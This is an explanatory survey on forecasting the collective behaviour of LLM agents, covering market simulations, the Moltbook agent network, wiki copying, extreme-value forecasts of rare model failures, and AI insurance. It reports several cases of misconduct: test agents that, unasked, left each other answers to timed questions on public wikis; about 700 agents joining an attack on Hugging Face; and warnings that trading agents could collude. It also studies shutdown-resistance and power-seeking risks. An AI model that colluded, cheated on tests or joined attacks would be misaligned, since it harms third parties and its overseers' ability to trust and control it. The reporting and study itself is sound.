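Real returns have heavy tails and clustered volatility, so simulated markets with LLM traders should ideally have both. In TwinMarket, a 2025 simulation by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions trade shares and read a social feed. The simulated returns had both properties, but many features of the market other than the agents' decisions could have produced them.

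In Itkin's trading test, described in the previous section, the distribution of returns depended heavily on price impact, or how far trades moved the price. DeepSeek and GPT-4o both tended to follow trends, copy other traders and sell shares that had made a profit. Traders fitted to the two models' choices produced returns with an excess kurtosis of about zero, the value for a bell curve, when price impact was moderate, and above 7 when it was stronger.

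Feedback like that in options hedging can explain the difference. If each 1% rise triggers buying that adds another 0.5%, the original move roughly doubles and then stops. If the buying adds a full 1%, the price keeps rising until something else stops it, such as a shortage of cash.

A forecaster therefore has to measure price impact separately. In real markets, the square-root law estimates the impact of large orders, but it may not apply to the small, fast reactions that matter in such a feedback loop.

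Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, added LLM agents to a simulated market that already had heavy tails. Most of its 1,000 traders followed fixed rules based on fundamental value, recent trends and random noise. The researchers replaced up to five traders with agents that used Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether to buy or sell, and gave these agents larger orders to increase their influence. Fixed rules still set the price and size of these orders. They ran each version five times for 500 simulated days.

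| One-minute returns | 18 Japanese shares | Simulation without LLM agents | Simulation with five LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 7.85 | 5.11 | 5.87 |
| Autocorrelation of absolute returns, 1 minute apart | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Autocorrelation of absolute returns, 10 minutes apart | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Correlation between absolute returns and volume | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Hashimoto and colleagues counted a market regularity as present when its measure was positive, so every version passed, but the sizes of the measures differ greatly. In the real shares, more than half of the correlation at one minute remained after ten minutes, while in the simulations it had almost disappeared. The LLM agents made little difference to this rapid decay or to the weak link between volatility and volume.

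The LLM agents may have contributed a different pattern. In the real data, returns tended to be lower after a share had come close to its highest price so far. The market of fixed rules showed practically no such effect. With five LLM agents, the average effect was at least as large as in the real data, but the standard deviation across the five runs was larger than that average, so the improvement is uncertain.

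The agents' individual decisions were clearer. In one run, the LLM agents placed 291 sell orders and 102 buy orders when the price was at a new high. They also kept their portfolios balanced, usually with between 11% and 48% of their wealth in shares, but this is less informative because the prompt told them to do so.

Some older models generate volatility clustering by letting traders switch to whichever approach has recently made more money. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLM agents switch this way. For each of four LLMs, 32 agents traded five US shares at actual 2024 prices. Every ten days, they could change between trading on company accounts and trading on price patterns. For each of four influences, the researchers prompted half of the agents to be sensitive to it and compared them with the other half.

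Prompting for loss aversion had the expected effect on all four models. Prompting agents to compare the profits of the two approaches had a statistically significant effect only on GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.04). Prompting them to follow the majority had a significant effect only on Qwen (p = 0.04). Sensitivity to mispricing had no significant effect on any model. With so many comparisons, one or both of the borderline results could be due to chance. Because the agents' orders did not move prices, the experiment tested an assumption behind volatility clustering but could not show whether clustering would appear.

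The agents in *Machine Spirits* did abandon an approach that earned them nothing. Their task was simpler and they soon saw the result of each forecast, which may have made switching easier. It is therefore too early to assume that LLM traders will produce clustered volatility through the same mechanism as the traders in the older models.

### AI agents in real markets by late 2026

Algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading volume in the United States and other major markets, according to a 2025 estimate that Anand and colleagues cite. The estimate covers many kinds of program, so it doesn't show how much trading LLM agents do. In May 2026, Anand and colleagues still expected systems that act with little human oversight to soon expand AI's role in finance.

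Saxena and colleagues mention a public test with real money, Alpha Arena, which in October 2025 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade on their own. The combined $60,000 is far too little to show how such agents would affect a large market. Using AI for advice is far more common. In a Lloyds Banking Group survey, 56% of UK adults had used AI in the previous year to help manage their money, though they could still decide for themselves whether to trade.

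The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. In October 2025, committee member Jonathan Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In an April 2026 letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank took a similar view of generative AI and autonomous agents, but said the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, because financial firms planned to use more advanced AI. The committee asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

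The Bank of England was also running its own simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes plans to test for herding, in which many agents make the same trades. In a June 2026 speech to central bankers, *Agents of change*, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said trading agents could amplify volatility if they all reacted in the same way, according to Constantin's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her as saying that relying on a person to approve every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic".

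The warnings had become more specific by November, when Hall said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ability of other traders to buy and sell without moving the price much (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month, the committee found in its assessment of financial stability that agents at different institutions that respond to similar information or interact with each other could add to volatility and to pressure on liquidity as their use expands (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

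These warnings describe what could happen, and the experiments support some more directly than others. In simulations, learning traders collude and investors withdraw together, but both results depend on how the programs learn. To test the warnings in a real market, regulators would need to know which orders came from AI agents and which agents used the same model. Anonymous order data doesn't include this information. Researchers had a similar problem with theories of order splitting, which they could not test properly until they had account-level data from Tokyo.

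## Activity and rare failures among deployed AI agents

AI agents also interact outside simulations. On Moltbook, a social platform that opened in January 2026, agents post in topic forums, comment on each other's posts and vote on them, while people are only supposed to watch. Posts compete for attention, although Moltbook is not a market, and the public record is long enough to check which patterns last from month to month.

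### Popularity and attention on Moltbook

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses the platform's first eight months, when 185,000 active agents wrote about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. A few posts and forums attracted much of the activity. The table gives the tail exponents, which are one less than the published exponents for the probability density.

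| Quantity | Tail exponent | How much rarer a value ten times larger is |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post | 1.22 | 17 times |
| Posts per forum | 0.54 | 3.5 times |
| Subscribers per forum | 1.40 | 25 times |

Market returns have an exponent near 3, so a move ten times larger is about 1,000 times rarer. Tails as heavy as Moltbook's make averages hard to forecast. A pure power law with an exponent below 1 has no finite average, so the average number of posts per forum would keep rising as the platform added forums, because some new forums would be far larger than any before them. The tail for comments is less extreme than its exponent suggests, since a curve that eventually falls faster than a power law fits the full eight months better.

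These figures leave out the five forums that every new agent joins, as well as posts flooded by spam. A forecast of the platform's total traffic would have to include both. The flooded posts were 0.8% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, about five days after launch, a single default forum held 70% of English-language posts.

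To measure how attention fades, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia calculated how much a post's total number of comments N grows in half an hour:

γ(t) = average of N(t)/N(t − 30 minutes) − 1

This growth fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the post's age, as an earlier study had found on Twitter. The fitted exponent was 1.23, so if comments grow by 20% per half hour when a post is one hour old, they grow by about 1.2% when it is ten hours old, compared with 2% if the exponent were exactly 1. The calculation excludes posts with 100 or more comments, which hold about 62% of all comments, so it describes ordinary posts better than the most popular ones.

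Voting was less like voting on human platforms. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. The researchers tested several explanations, including downvotes and the author's reputation, and none accounted for the difference.

### What differs from human networks

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compares a snapshot of Moltbook from 2 February 2026 with published data on human networks. The snapshot contained 17,417 agents and 161,320 links, each meaning that one agent had replied to another at least once. A human network of that size would have a similar number of links. Hou and Ji conclude that interaction on Moltbook grows with the population as it does among people, but a single snapshot cannot show growth.

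The tenth of agents that received the most attention got nearly half of all incoming links. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that agents returned only 1.1% of links, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. Highly connected agents interacted mostly with poorly connected ones, and the network divided into more distinct communities than chance would produce.

Discussions were also shallow. In threads with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had only three levels, and this hardly changed as threads grew. A forecaster who relied on human data would therefore predict fairly well how quickly interest in a post fades, but would greatly overestimate the back-and-forth between agents.

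### Human involvement and an unusual launch

It is unclear how much of this behaviour came from AI agents acting on their own. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts registered soon after launch. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some people also got around the platform's checks to run spam campaigns. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that activity peaks during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people often trigger the posts. By contrast, *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports an account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, about once every three and a half minutes.

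Li tried to use timing to separate autonomous agents from human-influenced ones. Moltbook agents usually wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% had a ratio below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous, and 55% had a ratio above 1, which Li counted as human-influenced.

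The first figure is probably too low. An agent that wakes on schedule, with a 20% chance of posting each time, has a ratio of √(1 − 0.2), or 0.89, even though nobody is prompting it. Its ratio would fall below 0.5 only if it posted on more than three quarters of its wakings.

Li's check on the method is also unconvincing. After a 44-hour shutdown, irregular posters returned first, which Li attributes to owners having to log their agents in again. But Li also attributes a surge of regular posting in the days after the restart to scheduled agents that didn't need their owners to log them in. The evidence of manipulation is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's main sample, nearly all of them on 5 February and often within seconds of each other.

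Many of the early studies also describe an unusual period. Hou and Ji's snapshot dates from the platform's first week, and Li's data cover two weeks. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

### Tests on later data

The eight-month Moltbook record is a partial test of whether the patterns from the launch could have served as forecasts. The distributions of posts and subscribers across forums lasted, as did the weak growth of upvotes. The decay of attention followed nearly the same curve for posts from seven different months, so a forecaster who had measured it in February could have used it in August. The power law for comments fitted the launch data well but not the full record.

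Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, used nine weeks of activity to predict which forums individual agents would post or comment in for the first time during the tenth week. Each method listed ten forums per agent.

| How the method chose the ten forums | Agents who used at least one of them |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0% |
| Content similar to the agent's own posts | 1.1% |
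| Forums used by similar agents | 2.9% |
| A learned profile of each agent | 3.1% |
| The most popular forums | 4.4% |
| Forums that share users with the agent's past ones | 4.5% |

The last two methods were statistically indistinguishable, and both beat the methods based on the learned preferences of each agent or its closest peers. More data about an agent did not help, and for agents with at least 100 past posts and comments, the learned profile did worst of all. When the researchers counted activity by the votes it received, the scores of the two best methods rose to 9% and 10%.

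In a separate test, the methods were trained on four weeks of data and used to forecast a week that came one to four weeks later. Accuracy did not fall as the gap grew, whereas recommendations for people usually get worse as their interests change. The test covered only agents that stayed active, and their number fell from 4,677 at the shortest gap to 1,895 at the longest.

Platform-wide popularity therefore predicted an agent's next forum better than the agent's own history did, though even the best list missed about nine agents in ten. The researchers suggest this is because many agents run on the same models and so have similar habits, and because most remember little between sessions. If they are right, an update to one widely used model could change many agents at once and make the old popularity figures less useful.

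### Copying on a public wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found they could edit a few small public wikis and began leaving each other answers to timed questions. Nobody had asked them to cooperate, and each agent lasted only an hour or two. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed 1,201 usernames from this episode. The wiki software kept every edit, so the researchers could reconstruct what each agent could see before it wrote.

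The agents copied what they saw roughly in proportion to how common it was. In the model of how they chose a page, an agent starts a new page with probability 26% and otherwise picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on that edit's page. A page with 20 of those edits is therefore chosen about 15% of the time. Each new edit makes the next agent more likely to choose the same page, so a few pages become very popular without being better than the rest. The model predicts that 2.8% of pages attract at least 20 usernames, and the actual figure was 3.1%.

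This match shows that heavy tails can arise from copying alone. It is not a forecast, because the 26% comes from the same record, as do the numbers of edits and pages per agent.

The model of wording is more useful to a forecaster. When two forms compete, such as two names for the same thing, an agent writes form A with probability

P = a + (1 − a − b)ρ

where ρ is the share of A in the examples it can see, and a and b are the probabilities of writing A or B out of habit, whatever the examples show. If agents follow this rule for long enough, the expected share of A settles at a/(a + b). With a = 0.20 and b = 0.08, it would approach 71% from any starting point.

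Agents without habits copy one another as in the voter model described earlier, so the winner depends on chance and on who wrote first. Terms that agents invented on the wiki were close to this case because habits added up to only 0.09 on average, compared with 0.28 for choices such as capital letters and number formats. A forecaster who knows the underlying model could therefore predict how agents will punctuate more easily than which new term they will adopt. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia warn that early writers on such a page could steer later agents, though they did not test this experimentally.

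### Extrapolating rare failures

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries before release, and users may then send it billions, so a failure that never appeared in testing can still be almost certain to happen. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Instead of recording whether a query caused a failure, they measure the probability p that it would. A model that refuses a request 999 times may comply on the next attempt, so even queries that seem safe carry information. They then convert each probability into a score:

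ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For a broad class of distributions, the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, this means

−ln Q(n) = K/n^d

The researchers estimate K and d from the ten highest scores in the test. If one query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%, −ln Q falls from 9.21 at n = 100 to 6.91 at n = 1,000, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by 0.75.

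| Number of queries | −ln Q | Failure probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

If the true multiplier were 0.7 or 0.8 instead of 0.75, the last figure would be 3.4% or 1.2%.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's Claude models. They mostly used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and for up to 500,000 in simulations. In the main tests, a failure was an answer with instructions for making a dangerous substance. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts their average errors into factors, so a factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

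| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 20 | 320 |

A forecast that is off by a factor of 50 can still be useful when the probability is tiny, as many of these were, and 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which also underestimates how often extreme market returns occur.

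The method did better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off. Its average error on these was 5 percentage points, but the error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no test query had produced a failure probability above 50%.

These tests extend at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. Attackers who learn from failed attempts would violate this assumption, and so might agents that read each other's messages, since one agent's bad answer becomes part of the next agent's prompt.

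### Which AI losses insurers cover

The calculation of the chance of at least one failure also assumes that failures are independent once the risk of each query is known. But deployed agents need not act independently. The testing organisation METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined a single attack on the AI company Hugging Face that July. For an insurer, whether failures happen together matters as much as how often they happen.

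Insurers have priced some losses from individual AI systems. In 2025, several insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla that covers legal claims when a company's AI tool performs worse than expected. The Financial Times reported that a drop in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% could qualify. The insurer can measure a system's accuracy before setting the price, much as a forecaster can query a single agent many times.

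In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three other insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Standard wording that lets US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover became available in January 2026.

They worry more about many claims with the same cause than about one large claim. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an error by an AI provider that led to thousands of losses at once. Chubb reportedly agreed to cover some AI risks, but not widespread incidents of this kind.

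Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an AI agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and nearly always between 70 and 130. Now suppose that a tenth of each client's risk comes from a fault in a model they all use. The expected number of claims is still about 100, but in most years there are about 90, and once in 1,000 years all 10,000 clients claim in the same year.

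The correlation between any two clients' losses is then only about 0.1, but by the formula for the variance floor, the 10,000 clients spread risk no better than ten independent ones. Selling more policies would not help, so the insurer would have to find clients who use other models, limit what it pays for a shared fault, or exclude such faults.
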